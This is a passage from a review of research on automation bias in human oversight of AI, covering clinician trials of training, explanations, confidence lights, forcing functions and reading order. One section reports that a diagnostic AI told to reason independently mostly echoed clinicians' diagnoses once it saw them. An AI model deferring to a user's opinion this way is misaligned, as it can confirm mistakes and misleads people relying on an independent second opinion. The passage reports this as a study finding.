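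Surveys of working staff have a different weakness, which is that they cannot easily show whether knowledge changes behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) studied nurses at one Romanian hospital centre who worked with software that warns of deteriorating patients. Nurses who knew more about the law on AI were much more likely to use the system according to procedure. Nurses with earlier training in AI governance also appeared to follow procedure more often, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the data to make the trained and untrained nurses more comparable. Knowledge may have led to correct use, or careful nurses may have both learned the rules and followed them. Nurses who follow procedure may also still fail to notice a false alarm or a deterioration that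 the software missed.

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports on a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did a diagnostic exercise in a web application with a built-in chatbot. The paper describes evidence on automation bias at this stage of training as limited. Such an exercise could measure what the lecture adds if some students did it before the lecture and others after, with the same errors planted for both groups.

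None of these studies involved lawyers, accountants or software developers. A law firm that buys a general AI course has to extrapolate from physicians and consultants, and the consultants' result gives it little reason to expect that a short introduction will improve error detection.

### Testing length and content

The two experiments can't show whether longer courses work better. The physicians' course lasted 20 hours and the consultants' overview was short, but the experiments also involved different professions, tasks and models, and only one had an untrained group. To test the effect of length, an employer would have to assign staff at random to a short or a long course, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong AI outputs.

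Content may matter more than length. Both courses taught prompting and the AI's limitations together, and these could work against each other. Suppose better prompts reduce wrong outputs from 10% to 8%, but the training also makes people more confident, so they catch only 45% of errors instead of 60%. Missed errors would rise from 4% of all outputs to 4.4%. A study could test for this effect by teaching one group prompting, another checking, and a third both. Staff could still learn both skills, but perhaps not in a single session that leaves them feeling like experts.

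To measure both detection and false rejections, a trial of a course needs at least four groups, with trained and untrained people each receiving either correct or flawed advice. Researchers could do the same with fewer people by giving each person both correct and flawed cases, provided they report the results for each kind separately.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan, where the group given flawed advice had 22 physicians and at most 66 cases with flawed advice. If untrained physicians diagnosed 62% of such cases correctly and a course raised this to 72%, each group would need about 350 of these cases for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of significance. That is nearly 120 physicians with three cases each. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same physician tend to be similar.

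## Showing reasons and confidence beside the AI's answer: trials with clinicians

Explanations and confidence signals appear beside the AI's answer, so, unlike a course, they don't rely on users remembering anything when a wrong answer appears. An explanation may be text or a highlighted part of an image, and a confidence signal may be a number or a colour.

An explanation exposes an AI's error only if the doctor can check it against the evidence and the check counts against the AI's answer. For example, an AI system might diagnose heart failure in a breathless patient who has pneumonia. If its explanation cites an enlarged heart on the X-ray, the doctor can look at the X-ray, see a heart of normal size and reject the diagnosis. But if the explanation cites only the patient's age, breathlessness and swollen ankles, all of it may be true, and the doctor may become more confident in the wrong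 diagnosis.

Language models can write fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when it came with an explanation, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### Image explanations for biased advice

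The best-known clinical test of explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023). The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to *The Hospitalist*, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

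The clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI advice to set a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). In other cases, the advice came from either a standard model or one that the researchers had made systematically biased.

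Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. That rise includes the effect of the predictions as well as any effect of the explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, which implies a baseline of about 73%. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference is about a fifth of the loss and was not statistically significant.

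The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction. But a highlighted area only shows which part of an image influenced the model. The clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it matters, then diagnose the patient without the model's help.

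Image explanations may also add little when the AI is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a map of the areas that most affected the prediction. The last increase, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. These averages don't show how often the surgeons caught a wrong prediction.

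### A language model's reasoning, step by step

Written reasoning might do better than a highlighted image because it can link each finding to the diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Their participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

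Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification; or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| | Diagnosis alone | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
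|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Change in accuracy from working without AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with sound and faulty explanations separately. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis alone (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2), but this difference was significant only at the 10% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

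As the bottom row of the table shows, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, and so did those who saw a diagnosis alone. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning seems protective only when compared with the ranked list.

Most of the advantage seems to come from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Asking it to reason step by step gave it one more correct diagnosis out of 20, and radiologists then followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often. Based on calculations from the published percentages and group sizes, radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone followed a correct one in about 67% of all their cases, compared with about 74% for those who saw the reasoning. This seven-point difference is as large as the whole advantage, so better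 error detection can explain little of it. About 4.4 points of the difference come from the extra correct diagnosis, and 2.8 come from radiologists being more willing to follow correct diagnoses.

The researchers did adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage (p = 0.016). But the group shown that reasoning could have caught errors at the same rate as the others and scored higher by accepting more right answers. The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats. However, the reported percentages imply that only eight cases qualified. The ranked-list group was right on 95.8% of them, and since that group usually followed wrong first suggestions, the advice was probably right in all or nearly all eight, so this comparison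 can't show much about catching errors.

The radiologists also didn't seem to judge the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning. They followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when its reasoning was faulty and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. These were different cases, so the small gap may not be due to the reasoning. But if the radiologists had been checking each step, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty.

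### Why the ranked list did so badly

Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses from GPT-4 followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong, even though doctors often make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right answer was second on the list.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. They cite research in which people fail to notice missing branches in fault trees, which are branching diagrams of possible causes. This could explain why radiologists missed the four diagnoses that the list left out, but not why they passed over a correct diagnosis listed second. The ranking may have encouraged them to take the first option.

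The radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital that relied on such ratings to choose a format would have had no reason to avoid the ranked list.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

Many chatbots now cite sources that users can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested how 46 physicians used answers with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model. They also rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer.

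The following figures cover questions on which the physician and the model initially disagreed.

| | No source rated as supporting the answer | At least one source rated as supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 34% | 77% |
| Wrong advice resisted | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who thought a source supported the answer were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures convert to a d′ (the measure of discrimination) of about 1.0 without a supporting source and 0.35 with one.

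The columns are split by the physicians' own ratings, so the comparison does not prove that the sources misled them. A physician who already found a wrong answer plausible would probably read its source more generously, and wrong answers with relevant-looking sources may be harder to detect in any case. But the figures show that opening a source and judging it favourably is poor evidence of a successful check. For example, a guideline can support treating a disease with a certain drug without indicating whether this patient has the disease.

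Results are mixed outside medicine too. Raees and Papangelis found that interventions, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies they reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, may help explain these differences. In their account, people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch.

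A procurement officer might ask an AI system for the notice period in a 60-page contract that takes 12 minutes to read. The officer believes that one answer in 20 is wrong and that a missed error would add two hours of work later. Checking would therefore take 12 minutes and save an average of six (5% of 120), so it is reasonable to skip it.

The officer would still need 12 minutes to find out whether the answer is right if the system only described how carefully it analysed the contract. Quoting the relevant clause with its page number would let the officer look it up in one minute. This check can miss errors, since a later page might amend the clause, but if it catches 80% of errors, it saves an average of 4.8 minutes and is worth doing.

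In general, a check pays if

**q·p·L > c**

where *q* is the share of errors the check would catch, *p* is the chance of an error as the person sees it, *L* is the cost of missing one, and *c* is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers *c*. A persuasive one can also lower *p*. If the polished answer convinces the officer that only one in 200 is wrong, the expected saving falls to about half a minute, and the officer skips even the one-minute check. The same explanation can make checking easier and make people feel less need to do it.

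This account fits the clinical results reasonably well. The highlighted image in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not make diagnosing respiratory failure quicker, and radiologists given GPT-4's reasoning still had to read the scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. But the account assumes that people know roughly how much effort a check will take and how much it will reveal. The physicians who misjudged the cited sources had already done a check, and it often wrongly reassured them.

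On this account, the most promising explanations are those that point to visible evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studied them in a task where people decided whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. The original image stayed central to the decision, so users could easily return to it. The paper cautions that the findings may not apply to longer tasks with several sources of evidence. Each X-ray was also always paired with the same advice, whether right or wrong, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the difficulty of the image.

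Some designs give only a partial explanation and leave the user to complete the reasoning, so they are closer to forced review than to an aid for quick checking.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

A confidence signal changes the user's estimate of *p* but not the effort of checking. To be useful, it has to vary with the case, because showing the model's average accuracy beside every answer is no better than a general warning at helping the user decide which answers to check.

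Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a general figure and a case-specific signal together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Their 2025 trial had found that flawed advice lowered trained physicians' scores, and they now tested whether a change to the screen could help. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the two cues. Every physician could consult ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

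Physicians in the treated group saw the cues when they opened a recommendation. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets appeared at the top. The researchers call this figure an anchor because it sets expectations. An accuracy rating for that recommendation appeared below it, with a red, orange or green light. The average of three language models' ratings determined both the rating shown and the colour.

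The trial's registration, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, names the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The panel therefore included the model that had produced the advice. It also sets out the colours:

- Red meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the test sets.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models gave 100%.

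Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, as in the 2025 trial. The treated group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This is one of the few randomised results in which practising physicians did better with an intervention aimed at automation bias. The estimate is imprecise, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from trivial to very large. The trial enrolled 72 physicians, although its registered plan was for 50. Researchers often recruit more people than planned, but the p-value would overstate the evidence if they chose to keep recruiting after seeing the results.

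### What the gain can and can't show

The abstract describes the cues as a way to preserve clinical judgement. However, the traffic light also gave the treated group three models' assessment of each recommendation, which the control group did not have. A physician could benefit by rejecting every recommendation with a red light, without thinking any harder than before. The improvement would then come from the three models, and the physician would be following one automated output instead of another.

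The source of the gain affects what a hospital should expect afterwards, even if the hospital cares only about better diagnoses. Physicians who had learned to examine evidence more carefully might keep doing so when the signal was unavailable or wrong, while those who had learned to follow the colours would not.

Adding a group that saw lights in random colours would help separate the two. Random colours carry no information, so if those physicians also improved, the lights would have been prompting more careful thought. The physicians would need to know that the lights could be unreliable, and an ethics committee might reasonably insist on written cases instead of real patients.

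The traffic light is a more likely source of the gain than the anchor, but confirming that would require groups that saw only one cue. The anchor is the same for every recommendation, so, like a general warning, it can mainly change how readily physicians accept advice. It may even have reduced the traffic light's benefit. Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so if the displayed test-set accuracy was well above 50%, the anchor made the advice look more reliable than it was.

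The single overall figure leaves a larger gap. The registered aim was to improve performance on cases with flawed recommendations, but the abstract reports one difference across all six cases, half flawed and half sound. Very different effects can produce the same average:

| Change on flawed cases | Change on sound cases | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
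| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +0.8 points |
| +19.2 points | −4.0 points | +7.6 points | −2.8 points |

These are calculations, not trial results, and they assume that the effects on each kind of case would stay the same in practice. If the cues lowered scores on sound cases by more than about 0.8 points, they would do net harm at a 5% error rate, despite the gain in the trial. Separate results for flawed and sound advice would show whether the drop was that large. Qazi and colleagues have promised to release the participants' data when the paper is published in a journal.

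### When the signal is wrong

Suppose that 5% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong, and that the light turns red for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 40 of the 50 wrong ones get a red light, but so do 95 of the 950 right ones, so about 30% of red lights mark an error. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, about 89% of red lights would mark an error.

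A physician who rejected everything with a red light would do well in the trial, but at work would discard 95 correct recommendations to catch 40 wrong ones. Checking the 135 red cases instead would find the same 40 errors, with far less effort than checking all 1,000.

The other ten errors have no red light. Only about 1.2% of recommendations without a red light are wrong, so physicians have good reason to check them less, which makes those ten errors harder to catch. Something similar happened in the life-support simulations, where students who had only experienced a reliable alarm mostly failed to notice the first fault it missed. Better signals leave fewer errors unflagged, but they may also make people less prepared for the ones that remain.

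The signal may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating text with mistakes it might not have made itself. A model may rate its own mistakes highly, and models from other companies may do the same because they learned from similar material. If all three models rated a wrong recommendation 95% and ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 80%, the light would be orange.

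Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between models. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% average 83%, so the light in this example would also be orange, even though one model's rating was only 50%. A display that showed the lowest rating, or flagged large disagreements, would catch such cases but would probably turn red for more correct recommendations too.

The registration includes a planned comparison of the cues' effects across the colours. A hospital considering such a display would learn most from cases where a wrong recommendation has a green or orange light, or a right one has a red light. A trial would need enough of both kinds to show whether physicians can overrule the signal when the patient's evidence contradicts it.

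## Making people reason before they accept: forced-review experiments

A physician can follow a traffic-light signal shown beside an AI recommendation without thinking about the patient. Cognitive forcing functions aim to make the physician reason first, for example by hiding the AI's diagnosis until the physician enters their own.

### From diagnostic errors to software design

The idea of forced review comes from research on why doctors misdiagnose patients. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes evidence that many of these errors come from biased reasoning or from putting the facts together badly, rather than from missing knowledge. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Experienced doctors need fast thinking to get through a shift, and they recognise most conditions correctly this way. A forcing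 function interrupts fast thinking at a point where a mistake would matter.

A hospital might require an emergency doctor to rule out a blood clot in the lung before sending home a patient with chest pain. This rule is a forcing function because it requires the doctor to act. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when a team pauses to reconsider, have the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnostic accuracy more than medical schools' lectures and simulations about common biases. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulator was not a forcing function because crews could ignore it.

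### Three ways to interrupt a quick yes

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether forcing functions would stop people from following wrong AI advice. They analysed answers from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

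The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. On three of every 12 scored questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. A participant could catch this by noticing, for instance, that the AI's list of ingredients omitted the rice in the photograph.

One group of questions came without AI. Two designs simply displayed the AI's suggestion with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each substitute. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three designs added a forcing function:

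- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked to see it.
- **Update:** the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the participant saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant used two designs, one after the other. The results did not differ significantly among the three forcing functions or between the two explanation-only designs, so the table combines the designs within each group.

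| | No AI | Explanation only | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

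When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled how often participants chose the correct ingredient. However, participants still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

Overall performance did not improve, which suggests that participants also rejected more correct suggestions. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, participants removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations alone and about 67% with a forcing function. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, that five-point drop offset most of the 19-point gain on wrong suggestions. The estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, and the drop could be due to chance.

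If both changes are real, the forcing functions reduce total errors only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they would add nearly four errors per 100 questions.

### What people liked, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the explanation-only designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task more difficult. They also trusted the AI less and wanted to use the system less, though both differences could be due to chance.

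The correlations show the trade-off more clearly. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Effective designs may be unpleasant, or people who already trust an AI may be more likely to follow its mistakes whichever design they use.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI's advice was wrong. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

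The gap was smaller for the first half of the task, which was choosing the right ingredient to remove. The share of correct choices rose from 8% to 29% for people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for people low in it, and both gains were significant. Forcing functions seem to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but people who enjoy thinking more often went on to find the best replacement. Employers might therefore need to help some staff correct the AI's mistakes as well as notice them.

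### Reviewing an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan and then a long draft based on it, so a reviewer has to judge the approach as well as the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on this kind of work with 214 online participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant reviewed five plans and their drafts, which GPT-4o had prepared for tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

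After a first look, participants did one of the following before giving their final judgement and written feedback:

- **Question assumptions:** choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed when it included that step.
- **Ask "what if":** choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** question assumptions, then ask "what if".
- **Neither:** click a "Proceed" button.

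Participants who questioned assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who asked "what if" accepted the most. No other difference in overreliance between two groups was significant, including the one between questioning assumptions and clicking "Proceed". Participants who questioned assumptions also doubted sound outputs least often, though that difference could be due to chance.

When Ghosh and colleagues then adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and people who questioned assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But the adjusted analysis reversed the order of all four groups, and it also showed participants doing better on flawed outputs than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. One possible explanation is that inaccurate feedback was coded as accurate. If so,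 the analysis would support questioning assumptions fairly strongly, but the evidence remains unclear without a correction or a new analysis.

Participants found the combination significantly more helpful than either prompt alone. According to the paper's abstract, people considered the "what if" prompt more helpful than questioning assumptions, but the two prompts' ratings did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred questioning assumptions and four preferred "what if". As with GPT-4's ranked lists, the helpfulness ratings did not show which version helps people catch errors.

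Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the combination failed to reduce overreliance further because it spread people's attention over too many questions. Asking "what if" also requires people to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, while an assumption is already present in the step they are reading. Participants did rate the combination as more mentally demanding than questioning assumptions alone.

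The design of the prompts may also have mattered. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about the assumptions in each step of each plan, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. The assumption questions therefore gave participants extra information about the plan, and this information, rather than the type of reasoning, may have helped them find the errors. A company that replaced these tailored questions with a standard one, such as "What has the AI assumed?", might get a weaker effect.

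### Leaving part of the work to the person

Another approach is to give people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

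Partial explanations led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still. This is a problem for the idea that people need to do some of the reasoning themselves. It fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. Someone who sees only half the steps of a proposed route has to work out the others before adding up the distances. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more from the explanations.

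A person can also answer smaller questions instead of judging the AI's complete answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared this with showing people the model's two most likely answers, using questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The wider study involved more than 420 members of the public and covered exam questions, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deception.

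With the two suggested answers, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly but by 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance, and report that people who worked on subtasks did not show the same pattern.

Neither conclusion is secure. People who saw the model's wrong answers did no worse than people without help, so the suggestions failed to help them but did not clearly mislead them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. They did according to its description of the method, but not according to its results section. We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that hiding the answers made the difference.

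In some cases, the subtasks also left people little to do. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, passed people the parts where it had low confidence, and combined the results. On a reading test, the method scored 25 points higher than unaided people, but the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so most of the gain must have come from the model. The method brought no improvement on conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, because the subtasks covered the topic of conversation, such as gardening, and none covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A professional who answers only the questions an AI selects can miss a problem that the AI has not detected.

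### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

Few of these participants were professionals doing their own job. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI, a model the company was considering for use, flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%.

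Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own decisions first, then saw the AI's results and could revise. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer. Experts often disagree about X-rays, so the most reliable figures come from findings on which the researchers expected the least disagreement. The middle four rows of the table use only those findings.

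| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after the first read |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Right decision when the AI was wrong (detection rate) | 62% | 66% |
| Wrong decision when the AI was right (false rejection rate) | 4% | 6% |
| Accepted a finding that the AI had wrongly flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a finding that the AI had also missed | 27% | 25% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

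Reading first raised the detection rate by four points and the false rejection rate by two, but the groups were small and these differences could easily be due to chance. Even if they were real, they would produce a net gain only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The AI disagreed with the reference answers on about 6% of all findings, so reading first would have done more harm than good unless a missed error was far more harmful than a false rejection. This fits the overall results, where neither group was clearly better and the AI alone, at 94%, was more accurate than both.

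There is better evidence that the timing changed how far the radiologists followed the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who read the case before seeing the flag. The influence was clearest around the 60% confidence cut-off for flags. Radiologists who saw flags from the start were about 24 percentage points more likely to mark a finding just above the cut-off than just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. For those who read first, the difference was only 11 points.

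The early flags had little effect on findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they did not. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If the result holds up, a reading order designed to protect against the most dangerous mistakes may mostly affect minor ones, because professionals already look carefully when a patient's life is at risk.

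### Holding on to the first answer

Radiologists who read first, before seeing the AI's output, changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions afterwards, and about 5% of the decisions on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably missed many useful corrections.

Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have made. They may look for evidence that supports it, or feel that changing it would waste their effort. Reading a case before seeing the AI's advice therefore protects a professional's judgement from the AI's influence, but it also makes them less likely to correct their own mistakes. The radiologists who read first seldom took the AI's advice and, unsurprisingly, rated the AI as less useful.

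Two earlier experiments on the same question, both with members of the public, gave mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people were slightly more accurate when they recorded a prediction first, while Fogliato's group found no difference in an earlier experiment.

Advice to read first is common anyway. The evaluators of an AI tool for MRI scans wrote in TIME that radiologists should read each scan carefully and then use the tool as a second opinion. This is a sensible precaution against the tool's errors, but Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital should also check whether radiologists ever change their minds after seeing the tool's output, since the second opinion has little value if they never act on it.

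### When the AI hears the doctor's opinion first

Whether the clinician or the chatbot answers first can also change the chatbot's answer. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and an AI system that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show which order helped clinicians catch more of its errors.

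The AI's diagnoses were also less independent when it answered after the clinician. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the researchers later examined 58 cases. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the clinician's answer, but in only 3% when it had not. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently.

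The AI could therefore repeat a doctor's mistake and appear to confirm it. Software could prevent this by having the AI record its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's, and showing the doctor the AI's diagnosis only after the doctor has finished. The two opinions would then be independent, which is the purpose of getting a second opinion.

In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram to provide independent opinions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first reader. Second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, and their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

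Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not remove enough of them. This experiment changed who gave the first opinion, not when a single radiologist saw the AI's advice. But it shows that professionals can be fairly sceptical of an AI and still make worse decisions if the AI gives them more errors to catch.

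### A first judgement needs skill

Recording an answer first only helps people whose answer is worth keeping. Let *a* be the share of the AI's wrong outputs for which the person's own first answer is right, and *s* the share of those right answers that the person keeps after seeing the AI. The detection rate is then roughly

**h ≈ a·s**

The formula leaves out people who switch from a wrong answer to a right one, which rarely happens when the AI is also wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, *a* was about 57% and *s* was 80%, which gives the detection rate of roughly 45% calculated earlier. A forcing function can raise *s*, but even if people never gave up a right answer, they would have caught only about 57% of the errors.

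Regular use of AI might lower *a* over time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

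The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients and unlikely to be chance alone (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5 points). However, the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison centres that never introduced it. Differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some or all of the change. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been less attentive on days without it rather than less skilled. The study was also too short to show whether the drop would continue or reverse.

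If the effect is real, it weakens the case for relying on human review as a permanent safeguard. Suppose a doctor's first answer is right in 80% of the cases an AI gets wrong, and the doctor keeps 90% of those correct answers. The doctor then catches 72% of the AI's errors. If the doctor's accuracy on these cases drops to 70%, detection falls to 63%, even though the software and the review procedure haven't changed.

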